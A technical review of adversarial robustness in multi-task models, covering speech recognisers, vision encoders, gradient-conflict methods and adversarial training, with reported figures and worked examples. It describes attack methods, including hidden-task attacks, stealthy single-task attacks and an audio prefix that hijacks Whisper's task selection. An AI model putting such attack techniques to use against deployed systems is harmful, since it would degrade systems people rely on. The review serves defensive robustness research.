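Dropping the CTC head as a defence might make a recogniser less accurate. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020), Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues tested a hybrid recogniser on recorded talks with and without its CTC head. On ordinary test speech, their baseline model's word error rate was 18.6% when CTC had half the weight at inference and 22.8% without it. In loud white noise, the rates were 68.3% and 78.8%. Das and Chau do not report clean error rates for their jointly trained models with and without the CTC head, so the effect of dropping it on those models' clean accuracy is unknown.

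Kürzinger and colleagues also attacked these models with a single gradient step, applied to the features computed from the audio. For two models trained partly on adversarial examples, keeping CTC at inference lowered the word error rate under attack from 63.3% to 56.8% and from 65.0% to 58.6%. It made little difference for the baseline (89.1% without CTC, 89.9% with it). This attack used only the decoder's loss, whereas Das and Chau included the CTC head in their attack whenever the recogniser used it. That difference may explain why these findings seem to contradict the 2022 result.

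On two synthetic sentences, attacking both heads worked less well than attacking one. For one sentence, the character error rate was 54.3% when the perturbation came from the decoder's gradients, 41.3% when it came from CTC's, and 34.8% when Kürzinger and colleagues averaged the two perturbations. Each perturbation moved every feature up or down by 0.3, so where the two had opposite signs, the average left the feature unchanged. Mao and colleagues expected this cancellation to protect multi-task models. It did not protect the hybrid recogniser against a 2022 attack, which had hundreds of steps to find changes that worked on both heads.

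Training on noisy speech is another possible remedy, and it leaves the heads in place. In the 2024 tests by Pizzi and colleagues, adding background noise, echoes and speed changes to the training data reduced the attack's success rate on one attention model from 88.3% to 74.0%. But the attack still succeeded every time on the CTC model and the transformer.

### Evidence from newer speech models

CTC and attention models again responded differently to an attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). The attack targets live speech and uses a language model to guess what the speaker will say next. It raised the word error rate of a wav2vec 2.0 CTC model from about 2% to 35.6%. The same perturbations raised the error rate of HuBERT, another CTC model, to 19%. The error rate of OpenAI's Whisper-small, an attention-based encoder-decoder model, stayed within about 1.5 points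 of its clean value of 4%.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recogniser have distinct robustness profiles, and note that a decoder can use context to correct damaged sounds. But Whisper also differs from the CTC models in its training data and in how it represents audio, so its decoder may not be the reason the attack failed to transfer. Xie and colleagues did not craft the attack against Whisper, and a failure to transfer is much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a direct attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports another attack that does transfer to both kinds of model. This attack alters learned features of the speech and rebuilds the audio from them, instead of adding noise to the recording.

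Whisper's extra tasks also create a risk that a pure transcription model doesn't have. Whisper can transcribe or translate speech, and its operator selects the task with special tokens fed to the decoder. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) describes how an attacker with no access to those tokens could play a short sound before the speech to make the model translate when it should transcribe. Creating the sound required the model's gradients, but the sound was designed to work on speech that wasn't used to train it.

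Another approach is to make the shared encoder robust before attaching any heads. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) did this for three pretrained speech encoders, including HuBERT, in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*. They then froze each encoder and trained simple classifiers on it to spot keywords and to recognise the speaker's intent, identity and emotion. None of these four tasks was transcription, so the researchers did not test a CTC head.

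With ordinary encoders, accuracy under attack was between 0.5% and 7.5%, although the perturbation's L2 norm was only about 3% of the speech's. Mousavi and colleagues trained the encoders on adversarial examples to keep the features in every layer close to their clean values, which did not require knowing the later tasks. Across the 12 combinations of encoder and task, accuracy under attack rose by an average of 46.4 percentage points. Adjusting the classifiers to leave a wider margin between classes added another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

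Their evaluation was also stricter than the one in 2022. They ran four attacks, two of them tailored to the defence, and counted an answer as correct only if it survived all four. For intent recognition on a wav2vec 2.0 encoder, accuracy was 68.3% under the most damaging single attack and 66.7% under all four together. Training the whole network on adversarial examples for that one task did better, at 77.5%, but it has to be repeated for each new task.

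On wav2vec 2.0, stabilising only the encoder's last layer gave an improvement of 22.6 points, about half the 43.8 points from stabilising all layers. Each classifier uses a weighted mix of the layers, with weights learned for its own task, so an attacker can reach it through any layer that remains unstable.

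## Does sharing more of the network let one attack damage several tasks?

When several heads use the same features, a perturbation that distorts those features reaches every head. An attacker who targets segmentation may therefore also damage the depth map without trying to. This can happen in the same network where attacks on different tasks partly cancel out, although the two effects seem contradictory.

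### How damage spreads through shared features

A small change δ to the input changes the encoder's features by about Jδ, where J is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each feature responds to each input value. If gᵢ is the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the features, that loss rises by about gᵢ · Jδ. Every head receives the same Jδ, but the loss changes little for a head that makes little use of the altered features, and another head's loss may even fall.

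Sharing an encoder can also make the tasks' input gradients more alike. Suppose an encoder turns two pixels into two features, and the first feature responds to its pixel ten times as strongly as the second does. The segmentation loss has the gradient (1, 1) with respect to the features and the depth loss has (1, −1), so the two heads use the features in unrelated ways. With respect to the pixels, the gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which point in almost the same direction. Their correlation is 0.98, for which the cancellation theorem gives a factor of 0.995 for two tasks, meaning almost no protection.

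If the depth gradient were (−1, 1) instead, the two input gradients would nearly cancel. A shared encoder can therefore make two tasks' gradients either more aligned or more opposed. Opposed gradients are a limited defence because this calculation holds only for small changes. A large distortion can push the features outside the range the heads were trained on, and both losses may then rise.

### Transfer at six levels of sharing

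In *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how damage from one attack spreads across segmentation, depth and surface normal tasks on NYUv2. In some of their models the three tasks share all five encoder blocks, in others they share only the early blocks and then branch, and in the rest each task has its own network.

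They attacked one task at a time with Auto-PGD and measured damage as the percentage by which each task's performance got worse. Their transfer rate is the average damage to the other tasks divided by the damage to the attacked task. At a rate of 0.46, an attack that makes the attacked task 100% worse makes the others 46% worse on average.

| Blocks shared | Attack on segmentation | Attack on surface normals | Attack on depth |
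|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (all) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0 (separate networks) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues report these as increases of 23 times for segmentation, 3.12 times for surface normals and 1.875 times for depth. The segmentation factor is so large because it starts from 0.02, and because that figure is rounded, the true factor could be between 18 and 31. The depth factor is measured from the model with one shared block. It is 1.5 when measured from separate networks, as the other two are.

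Because the transfer rate is a ratio, a higher value could mean that the attack damaged the other tasks more or that it damaged the target less. Combining the transfer rates with the average damage that Zhang and colleagues report for the same attacks gives separate estimates of the damage to the target and to the other tasks.

| Task attacked | Damage to it, separate networks | Damage to it, all blocks shared | Damage to the others, separate networks | Damage to the others, all blocks shared |
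|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 89% | 88% | 2% | 41% |
| Surface normals | 53% | 101% | 9% | 54% |
| Depth | 189% | 308% | 19% | 46% |

Sharing more of the network spread the damage further to other tasks in every case. When segmentation was the target, sharing more did not change how much the attack damaged it. When either of the other two tasks was the target, sharing more also increased the damage to that task, which is the opposite of what Mao and colleagues found for most task pairs in 2020.

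Zhang and colleagues' measure divides by clean performance, as relative task vulnerability does, so better clean accuracy may explain some of that disagreement. Readers cannot check this because the paper does not report clean accuracy at each level of sharing. For the same reason, they cannot check the paper's claim that sharing makes the tasks more accurate, though less robust.

### An attack that balances the tasks

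Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack meant to damage every task at once. At each step it moves the pixels in the direction

sign(Σ ∇ₓLᵢ / Lᵢ)

which divides each task's input gradient by that task's current loss. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres would multiply both the depth loss and its gradient by 100, so a task can no longer dominate because of its units. As a task's loss grows, its weight falls and the attack turns towards the others.

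Ghamizi and colleagues' WGD attack does the reverse, as Zhang and colleagues also point out. The balanced attack did more damage than WGD at every attack budget they tried.

The balanced attack maximises the average relative rise in loss, which can leave a task unharmed. Suppose the segmentation loss is 0.5 with an input gradient of (1, 2), and the depth loss is 5 with a gradient of (−5, 4). Dividing each gradient by its loss and adding the results gives (1, 4.8), so the attack increases both pixel values. With a budget of 0.01 per pixel, the segmentation loss rises by 6% and the depth loss falls by 0.2%. An attack on the unweighted sum of the losses would have raised both by about 2%.

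On NYUv2, with a budget of 8/255, the balanced version of Auto-PGD did 88% average damage to separate networks and 109% to the fully shared model. All 24 models with any sharing were damaged more than the separate networks, but among those models the amount of sharing predicted the damage poorly. Of the 23 partly shared models, 14 were damaged more than the fully shared one. The most damaged model, at 131%, shared the first block among all three tasks and the next two blocks between two of them.

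Tiny-Taskonomy, a smaller version of the indoor collection with five tasks, gave the opposite result. Average damage was 270% for separate networks and 193% for the fully shared model, and all 14 models with some sharing did better than the separate networks. Segmentation probably drives these averages, because Zhang and colleagues measured damage on this dataset by each task's loss, and the cross-entropy loss for segmentation can grow very large. Attacks on surface normals alone followed the NYUv2 pattern, with average damage rising from 23% to 76%. The evidence that sharing helps an attack spread is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes a model weaker against an attack on all tasks at once.

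An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023), gives the same transfer figures and main results but uses a different name for the attack. *Neurocomputing* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025. The accepted manuscript adds the comparison with WGD and a full set of transfer rates but still gives 1.875 for depth.

### Can an attacker reach a hidden task?

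A shared encoder may also expose a task that the attacker knows nothing about. In *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024) give the example of a face recogniser at a building's entrance that secretly estimates each visitor's age and gender. The attacker has the encoder and can use the visible head, but has no access to the hidden head and no labelled data for its task. This is realistic when a developer attaches new heads to a public pretrained encoder and leaves the encoder unchanged.

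Their attack makes use of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose one skill while it trains on others.

1. The attacker copies the encoder and trains the copy further on the visible tasks alone, so that it loses features that only the hidden task needs.
2. The attacker passes an image through the copy and records the resulting features.
3. The attacker searches for a small perturbation that makes the original encoder produce those same features.

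The features then lack the information the hidden head uses but keep what the visible heads use. On photographs of faces and clothing, Zhe and colleagues report that hidden tasks lost at least 20% more performance than under earlier attacks that need no access to the target, while the effect on visible tasks was limited. Keeping a head secret is therefore weak protection if the encoder is public. The method should work less well when the hidden task depends on the same features as a visible one, because the copy would keep those features for the visible task.

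*Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a related attack that assumes the attacker can see every task. It damages one chosen task while keeping the others near their normal performance, and it worked on NYUv2 and Cityscapes even against adversarially trained models. So damage can spread between tasks through a shared encoder, but a careful attacker can often prevent this.

One attack can also damage separate models if they were built on the same encoder. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) presents perturbations that fool both CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, and the detection and segmentation models that other researchers built on it. The method builds each perturbation in two stages to reduce conflict between the tasks' gradients, which suggests that an attack on one model does not transfer well to the others without extra work.

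### Separating the tasks earlier

The most direct remedy is to let the tasks branch sooner, and its main drawback is that it uses more memory. The fully shared NYUv2 model has 21.3 million parameters, while three separate networks have 63.8 million in total. Giving each task its own final block raises the total from 21.3 million to 47.5 million, because that block holds about 60% of the encoder's parameters. Giving each task its own last two blocks raises it to 61.1 million.

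Separating the remaining three blocks adds only 4% more parameters, and it cuts the transfer rate from 0.22 to 0.02 for attacks on segmentation and from 0.33 to 0.17 for attacks on surface normals. However, early blocks process large feature maps despite having few parameters, so running a copy for each task takes extra computation.

Using separate networks helps most against an attacker who has access to only one of them or cares about only one task. When Zhang and colleagues crafted images on the fully shared model and fed them to separate networks, the average damage was 25%, less than half of what a direct attack achieved. Damage to partly shared models was between 27% and 44%. Separation does little to stop an attacker with full access, who can attack all the networks together. On NYUv2, this caused 88% average damage to separate networks.

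One attack can also damage separate networks if their designs are similar. Chen and colleagues attacked 11 driving models that share no weights, six for object detection (drawing a labelled box around each object) and five for instance segmentation (outlining each object). They scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. An attack on a detector with a ResNet-50 encoder cut its score from 30.2 to 0.18. The same altered images cut the score of a segmentation model with a ResNet-50 encoder from 19.8 to 1.5, while a segmentation model with a transformer encoder fell only from 21.0 to 9.4.

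That is far more transfer than Zhang and colleagues saw between separate networks, but the perturbation budget was twice as large, at 16/255, and detection and instance segmentation are nearly the same task. Still, a developer who uses separate encoders would be wise to give each a different design.

### Checking whether the outputs agree

Chen and colleagues propose another remedy, which leaves the networks unchanged and checks whether the detector and the segmentation model agree. They count an object as consistent when both models give it the same label and their regions overlap enough, for example by 50%. They divide the number of consistent objects by each model's total, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight and six match, the fractions are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The system flags any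 image whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

They tested all 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street images and attacked versions of them. They measured the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one. Every pair exceeded 85%, most exceeded 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. In their conclusion, they call this last figure a detection rate, but an AUC doesn't measure how many attacks the check catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The false-alarm rate matters in a car because, at the 20 frames per second that Chen and colleagues report, falsely flagging 1% of clean frames would mean an alarm every five seconds on average.

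The pairs that detected attacks best had similar designs, so attacks transferred easily between them. Both outputs broke, but they showed different numbers of false objects in different places. A less similar pair is worse at detecting an attack but more likely to leave one output usable after detection.

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that target both models. A joint attack maximises the sum of the two losses, and their adaptive attack adds a term that rewards similar outputs. The table gives their results for one pair.

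| Attack | Detection score | Segmentation score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack ruined both outputs and raised consistency more than halfway from its level under the single-model attacks back to its clean level. Even when the attack put almost all its weight (0.995) on agreement, the check's AUC was 0.95. This is a better test than many defences get, but it probably overstates the protection. The attack optimised similarity between the models' raw proposals, before the filtering step that produces the final objects, rather than the score that the check uses. Judging by the clean scores, the test also used a pair with different encoders, not one of the similar pairs that reached 99.9%.

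An attacker with a narrower aim might evade the check more easily. If both models correctly find ten objects and the attacker hides the same pedestrian from both, the remaining nine all match and the score is a perfect 1. Chen and colleagues' attacks caused errors throughout the image, which are much easier to notice. They also found that the check becomes less reliable as the perturbation shrinks. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 detector had already lost more than a third of its score.

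The check adds little overhead to a vehicle that already runs both models, which together take up 350 megabytes. It can also detect physical attacks. Chen and colleagues printed an altered stop sign that fooled the detector at 20 and 25 metres, and the system flagged it because the segmentation model still recognized the sign.

None of the 30 pairs shared an encoder, so the results do not show how well the check would work inside a true multi-task model. An attack that damages only one task should be easy to catch there, because the outputs would disagree. Errors coordinated across tasks are harder to catch, and a shared encoder might make them easier to produce, since the attacker would have only one set of features to control.

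## Do conflicting task gradients weaken robustness, and does resolving them help?

Separate encoders limit how far damage spreads, but they need more memory. An alternative is to keep a shared encoder and change how the tasks train it. When two tasks' parameter gradients conflict, a training step that lowers one loss raises the other, and the encoder may end up performing poorly on one task. Several algorithms combine the gradients to reduce this problem, and they often improve results on clean inputs. Hardly anyone has tested whether they also make a model harder to attack, so that claim is mostly an inference.

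### How conflict holds back one task

Suppose two tasks share two encoder parameters, and their losses have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The inner product is −1, so the gradients conflict. Ordinary training with equal weights adds them, which gives (0, 1), and subtracts a small multiple of the sum from the parameters. Subtracting a tenth of it lowers the second loss by about 0.1 and leaves the first unchanged. If the second gradient were twice as long, the sum would be (−1, 2), and subtracting a tenth of it would raise the first loss by about 0.1. Over many such steps, the encoder learns features that help the second task and hurt the first.

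A single training step with conflicting gradients does little harm, since later steps can make up for it. *GCond* (Limarenko and Studenikina, 2025) describes conflict as most damaging when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the losses curve sharply.

Some conflict is also unavoidable. At a minimum of the summed loss, the tasks' gradients add to zero, so with two tasks either both gradients are zero or they point in opposite directions. Conflict late in training may therefore mean only that the model has reached a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves both tasks.

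### Three ways to combine the gradients

*Gradient surgery*, or PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes another task. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced it.

1. Compute each task's parameter gradient separately.
2. Take one task's gradient and compare it with the other tasks' gradients in random order.
3. Where the inner product is negative, replace g₁ with g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²)g₂, which is at right angles to g₂. Otherwise leave g₁ alone.
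4. Do the same for every task and add up the results.

In the example, g₁·g₂ is −1 and ‖g₂‖² is 2, so g₁ becomes (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). Removing the part of g₂ that opposes g₁ gives (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). The sum is (0.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 1), so a small step now lowers both losses.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the update that maximizes the smallest improvement across tasks. It does this by choosing non-negative task weights that sum to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Here the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the update is (0.2, 0.4). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.2, so both losses fall at the same rate. If the shortest combination has length zero, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point and MGDA stops.

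Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) is also designed to help the worst-off task, but its update must stay within a set distance of the average gradient, which here is (0, 0.5). With a distance of 0.1, the update is (0.1, 0.5). A distance of zero gives ordinary training, and a distance of 0.25 gives (0.25, 0.5), which points the same way as MGDA's update.

The table shows how much each loss falls, to first order, when every method takes a step of length 0.1.

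| Method | Update | Fall in first loss | Fall in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.100 |
| CAGrad, distance 0.1 | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.020 | 0.078 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.045 | 0.045 |

At a fixed step length, each method helps the first task by slowing the second. When the step length is not fixed, PCGrad seems to help the first task without slowing the second, but its update is 58% longer than the plain sum of the task gradients. Experiments comparing these methods should therefore tune the step size separately for each.

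PCGrad also has a weaker theoretical basis than the other two. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that it does not optimise a clear objective at each step and that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks. The random order matters greatly in practice, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right. All these methods also need more computation and memory than adding up the losses. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) explains that they have to compute and store a gradient for every task and solve an extra problem at each step.

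### How common is conflict?

Conflict seems to depend heavily on the kind of model and task. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe it as common in vision models and small language models but rare in large language models. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six kinds of source. They measured the cosine between gradients from different parts of the data, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine seldom fell below −0.1 between languages and was mostly positive between the English sources. PCGrad performed much like ordinary training on mixed batches, as expected if there was little conflict to remove.

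These "tasks" were different sources of text for a single language model. The finding may not carry over to pairs such as segmentation and depth estimation, or transcription and accent classification, whose outputs and losses differ. Li and colleagues also saw the gradients become less similar as training went on, so measuring them early could underestimate how often they conflict.

Limarenko and Studenikina found stronger conflict in vision models that reconstruct hidden parts of an image, but they deliberately created it. Their models had one task and two losses: L1, which measures the error at each pixel, and SSIM, which compares the structure of image patches. They calculated these losses on differently scaled pixel values to make the conflict worse. Their experiments therefore test ways to resolve conflict but don't show how often it arises in normal training.

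The GCond method addresses a problem with measuring conflict between gradients. Training estimates each gradient from a small batch of images, and two noisy estimates can point in opposite directions even when the true gradients agree. GCond therefore averages each loss's gradient over several batches before checking for conflict. Averaging over 24 independent batches would cut the variance to 1/24 of that from a single batch. If the averaged gradients still conflict severely, GCond leaves one unchanged and projects the other, favouring the gradient whose direction has been steadier.

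On ImageNet photographs and CT scans, GCond reached lower reconstruction losses than PCGrad, CAGrad and GradNorm, and its faster version halved the computing time. It also worked on larger vision networks. Limarenko and Studenikina judged the models by reconstruction error, memory and speed, none of which measures robustness to adversarial attacks.

### Does better training mean better robustness?

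Resolving gradient conflict could improve robustness if it gave the encoder better features for the main task. But lowering the loss on clean images does not necessarily make the input gradient smaller, and in the 2020 Taskonomy scores, the best partner tasks for clean accuracy were never the best under attack. Resolving conflict might even reduce robustness by speeding up training, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training a classifier for too long makes it less robust.

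There is also a tension between this remedy and the original argument for multi-task robustness, which relies on opposed input gradients. Consider the simplest encoder, a single linear layer that turns the pixels x into features Wx. Let a₁ and a₂ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the features. For a single image, the inner products are

- (a₁·a₂)‖x‖² for the parameter gradients;
- a₁·(WWᵀa₂) for the input gradients.

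If the features are equally sensitive to the pixels and independent of one another, WWᵀ only rescales a₂, so the two inner products have the same sign. Tasks that conflict in training then also have opposed input gradients, which Mao and colleagues expected to weaken a joint attack.

When features differ in how sensitive they are to their pixels, the tasks' parameter gradients can conflict without protecting the model from attack. For example, if a₁ = (1, 1) and a₂ = (−2, 1), the parameter gradients conflict because a₁·a₂ is −1. But if the second feature is ten times as sensitive to its pixel as the first, the input gradients are (1, 10) and (−2, 10), which point in almost the same direction.

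In 2023, *GAT* reported a result that appears to contradict the idea that conflict weakens robustness. Among multi-task models trained on adversarial examples, those with more closely aligned task gradients tended to be less robust, with a correlation of −0.87 between robust accuracy and the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The theorem behind the measurement concerns input gradients. If the measured gradients were also input gradients, the result supports the cancellation argument and does not bear on conflict in training. If they were parameter gradients, greater conflict was associated with greater robustness. *GAT* reported no such relationship for the cosine in models trained without adversarial examples.

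Some work on "robust" multi-task learning studies degraded inputs rather than adversarial ones. *RobuMTL* (Shaffee and Reda, 2026) improves performance in rain, snow, fog, noise and blur. These conditions are not chosen to maximise the model's loss, so the results do not show how the model would perform against an attacker.

### A one-step attack on overlapping digits

The most direct test under adversarial attack is an experiment in *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* that compares several versions of MGDA on Multi-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Identifying each digit is a separate task with its own head on a shared ResNet-18 encoder.

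Every method in the comparison trained on the same "distributionally robust" objective, which prepares each task for the worst plausible shift in its data. The objective's measure of shift size allows only changes to how much each training image counts. It cannot represent altered pixels, so it does not directly prepare the model for an adversarial attack.

The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The table gives accuracy in per cent. The double-clip and double-loop methods are the paper's own, and MoCo is an existing variant of MGDA.

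| Training method | Two digits, clean | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.08 | Three digits, clean | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-clip MGDA | 95.66 | 83.48 | 57.13 | 98.76 | 97.59 | 86.65 |
| MoCo | 94.49 | 77.69 | 56.43 | 98.27 | 96.62 | 83.43 |
| Double-loop MGDA | 92.80 | 72.81 | 51.63 | 97.49 | 95.38 | 79.88 |
| MGDA | 89.44 | 62.61 | 48.30 | 96.34 | 92.85 | 75.18 |

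Four other existing methods scored close to MGDA at the largest budget, with 46% to 48% on two digits and 73% to 75% on three. The paper claims that its own methods give more robust models. This is true of the double-clip method, but MoCo beat the double-loop method at every budget.

Part of the double-clip method's lead over MGDA comes from better clean accuracy. With two digits and a budget of 0.08, it was 8.8 points ahead, but it was already 6.2 points ahead on clean images. At a budget of 0.01 the lead was 20.9 points, so clean accuracy cannot explain all of it. The double-clip method limits the size of updates to both the parameters and the task weights, which may have helped by making training more stable rather than by reducing conflict. The comparison also includes no model trained with equal weights, PCGrad or CAGrad, so it cannot show whether resolving conflict helped.

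The attack is another weakness, because it gained much less from a larger budget than it should have. With two digits, the MGDA model's accuracy fell to 52.19% at a budget of 0.03 and only to 48.30% at 0.08. Accuracy would level off near 50% if the attack ruined the reading of one digit and left the other almost intact, assuming the score is an average over both. That could easily happen here, because FGSM followed the sum of the tasks' gradients. Reporting separate accuracies for each digit, under attacks on each digit alone, would show whether it did.

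FGSM can show that a model is vulnerable, but withstanding it is weak evidence of robustness. Digit images are also easy to defend because they are mostly black and white. A network can ignore many small changes to them by treating each pixel as either dark or light, which doesn't work for street scenes or speech.

An attacker can use PCGrad to get around the cancellation. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models that generate each action over several steps. The attack places a patch in the camera's view to disrupt several of these steps at once. With five steps targeted, the attack succeeded 77% of the time when it summed their input gradients and 100% when it combined them with PCGrad. With ten steps, success rose from 14.9% to 30.9%. A model that withstands an attack on the summed loss may therefore fail against an attacker who resolves the gradient conflicts first.

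### Stronger attacks on single-task models

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a multi-task model with PCGrad, MGDA or CAGrad on clean data and then tests each task with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers trained on a single task with two losses, one for clean images and one for adversarial examples. The two losses share all of the model's parameters, and their gradients can conflict just as the gradients of two tasks can.

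Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, adapted gradient surgery to this setting. They set a target for the cosine between the update and the clean gradient, such as 0.8. If the adversarial gradient's cosine with the clean gradient is below the target, they add just enough of the clean gradient to reach it. Otherwise, they use the clean gradient alone.

This favours clean accuracy and sometimes reduces robustness. For example, if the clean gradient is (1, 0) and the adversarial gradient is (−1, 1), the update is (1.33, 1). A step of length 0.1 lowers the clean loss by 0.08 but raises the adversarial loss by 0.02.

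The reported gains in robustness are still very large. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 tests. The baseline is adversarial training that weights the two losses equally.

| Attack | Baseline, 8/255 | Conflict-aware, 8/255 | Baseline, 32/255 | Conflict-aware, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 51.9 | 76.5 | 37.9 | 70.7 |
| PGD | 47.0 | 74.4 | 38.8 | 70.3 |
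| Auto-PGD | 40.0 | 63.0 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Targeted FAB | 65.4 | 68.6 | 45.1 | 40.4 |

The results for PGD are hard to believe. Quadrupling the budget to 32/255, an eighth of the full pixel range, lowered the conflict-aware model's score by only four points. PGD also did barely more damage than a single-step attack. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked their own models by raising the budget and confirming that accuracy fell smoothly to zero. The conflict-aware model's PGD scores are far from that pattern. The baseline's PGD scores are suspiciously flat too, so the attack may have been weak against both models.

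The gain is still 23 points under Auto-PGD at 8/255. Under targeted FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary between classes, the gain shrinks to 3 points, and at 32/255 the baseline does better. Xue and colleagues also used AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and describe the overall gains there as more limited.

Changing how a network is trained can make PGD results misleading in other ways. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), replacing ordinary training with reinforcement learning raised a small CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under PGD attack from about 5% to 56%. The paper attributes the increase to gradients that make it hard for PGD to find damaging directions, and notes that AutoAttack can find those directions even when gradients are unreliable.

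In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the clean gradient. They argue that the angle between two gradients does not show how an update will affect robustness, so they measure the effect directly. Their method starts with three gradients: one from clean images, one from adversarial examples, and one from adversarial examples after a small, harmful change to the network's weights. Changing the weights this way is called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which is also the baseline.

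1. Take a small trial step along each gradient in turn, restoring the network afterwards.
2. Record how each step changes the margin on the adversarial examples, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.
3. Choose the combination of gradients with the best predicted margins. The coefficients must add up to one, but any of them can be negative, and a radius R limits their overall size.
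4. Use that combination for the real update.

The method soon gave the clean gradient a negative coefficient in almost every batch. When Ye and colleagues fixed this coefficient and let the other two vary, lowering it from 0.1 to −0.2 raised PGD accuracy from 55.5% to 57.4% but cut clean accuracy from 84.9% to 81.2%. Even with a negative coefficient, the full update seldom pointed against the clean gradient, because the two adversarial gradients pointed partly in the same direction as the clean one. At R = 0.8, the update had a positive component along the clean gradient in every batch over the last 50 epochs.

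The next table gives the averages of three training runs on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.62 | 56.48 | 51.07 |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75 | 56.51 | 51.25 |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19 | 58.95 | 50.71 |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77 | 59.23 | 49.96 |

Judged by PGD alone, R = 1.2 would be the best choice because it gained 2.8 points over AWP, but under AutoAttack that model was 1.1 points worse. At R = 0.8, the AutoAttack gain was only 0.2 points, smaller than the variation between runs. Ye and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest PGD accuracy on the test images, which somewhat inflates the PGD scores for every method.

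The results on CIFAR-100 were better. At R = 0.8, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 25.8% to 27.5% and clean accuracy from 54.0% to 57.8%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with the same R and a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with AWP but only 0.6 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Combining gradients better can therefore slightly improve accuracy under a strong attack, at least in a classifier already trained on adversarial examples.

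## Do auxiliary tasks help when the model is also trained on adversarial examples?

Adversarial training improves robustness far more than auxiliary tasks do, but combining the two can help further. In experiments so far, adding a well-chosen auxiliary task has raised an adversarially trained model's score under strong attack by a few points, but a badly chosen one has removed most of the model's robustness. The largest reported gains come from tests with PGD, the same attack used to train the models.

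### Which loss the training attack maximises

Adversarial training solves the min-max problem

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the perturbation and y for the correct output. PGD approximates the maximum for each batch of images, and a training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed images.

When adversarial training involves several tasks, developers have to choose a loss for the attack and a loss for the training step. The attack can maximise the main task's loss, an auxiliary task's loss or a weighted sum of the task losses. The training step can minimise any mixture of the task losses, on clean images, perturbed images or both. If the attack maximises a sum that one task dominates, the other tasks train on weaker adversarial examples.

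The choice also affects how much computation training needs. A ten-step attack takes ten gradient computations per batch, and the training step takes one more. An auxiliary task used only in the training step adds little more than the computation for its own head. Adding a second ten-step attack and a training step on its images doubles the total from 11 gradient computations to 22.

### Segmentation and depth on street scenes

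Mao and colleagues repeated their 2020 Cityscapes experiment, this time with adversarial training, using a perturbation budget of 4/255 and an auxiliary-task weight of 0.01. The table gives segmentation scores, where higher is better.

| Auxiliary task added to segmentation | Clean score | Score under Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.95 | 17.05 |
| Depth | 43.27 | 19.45 |
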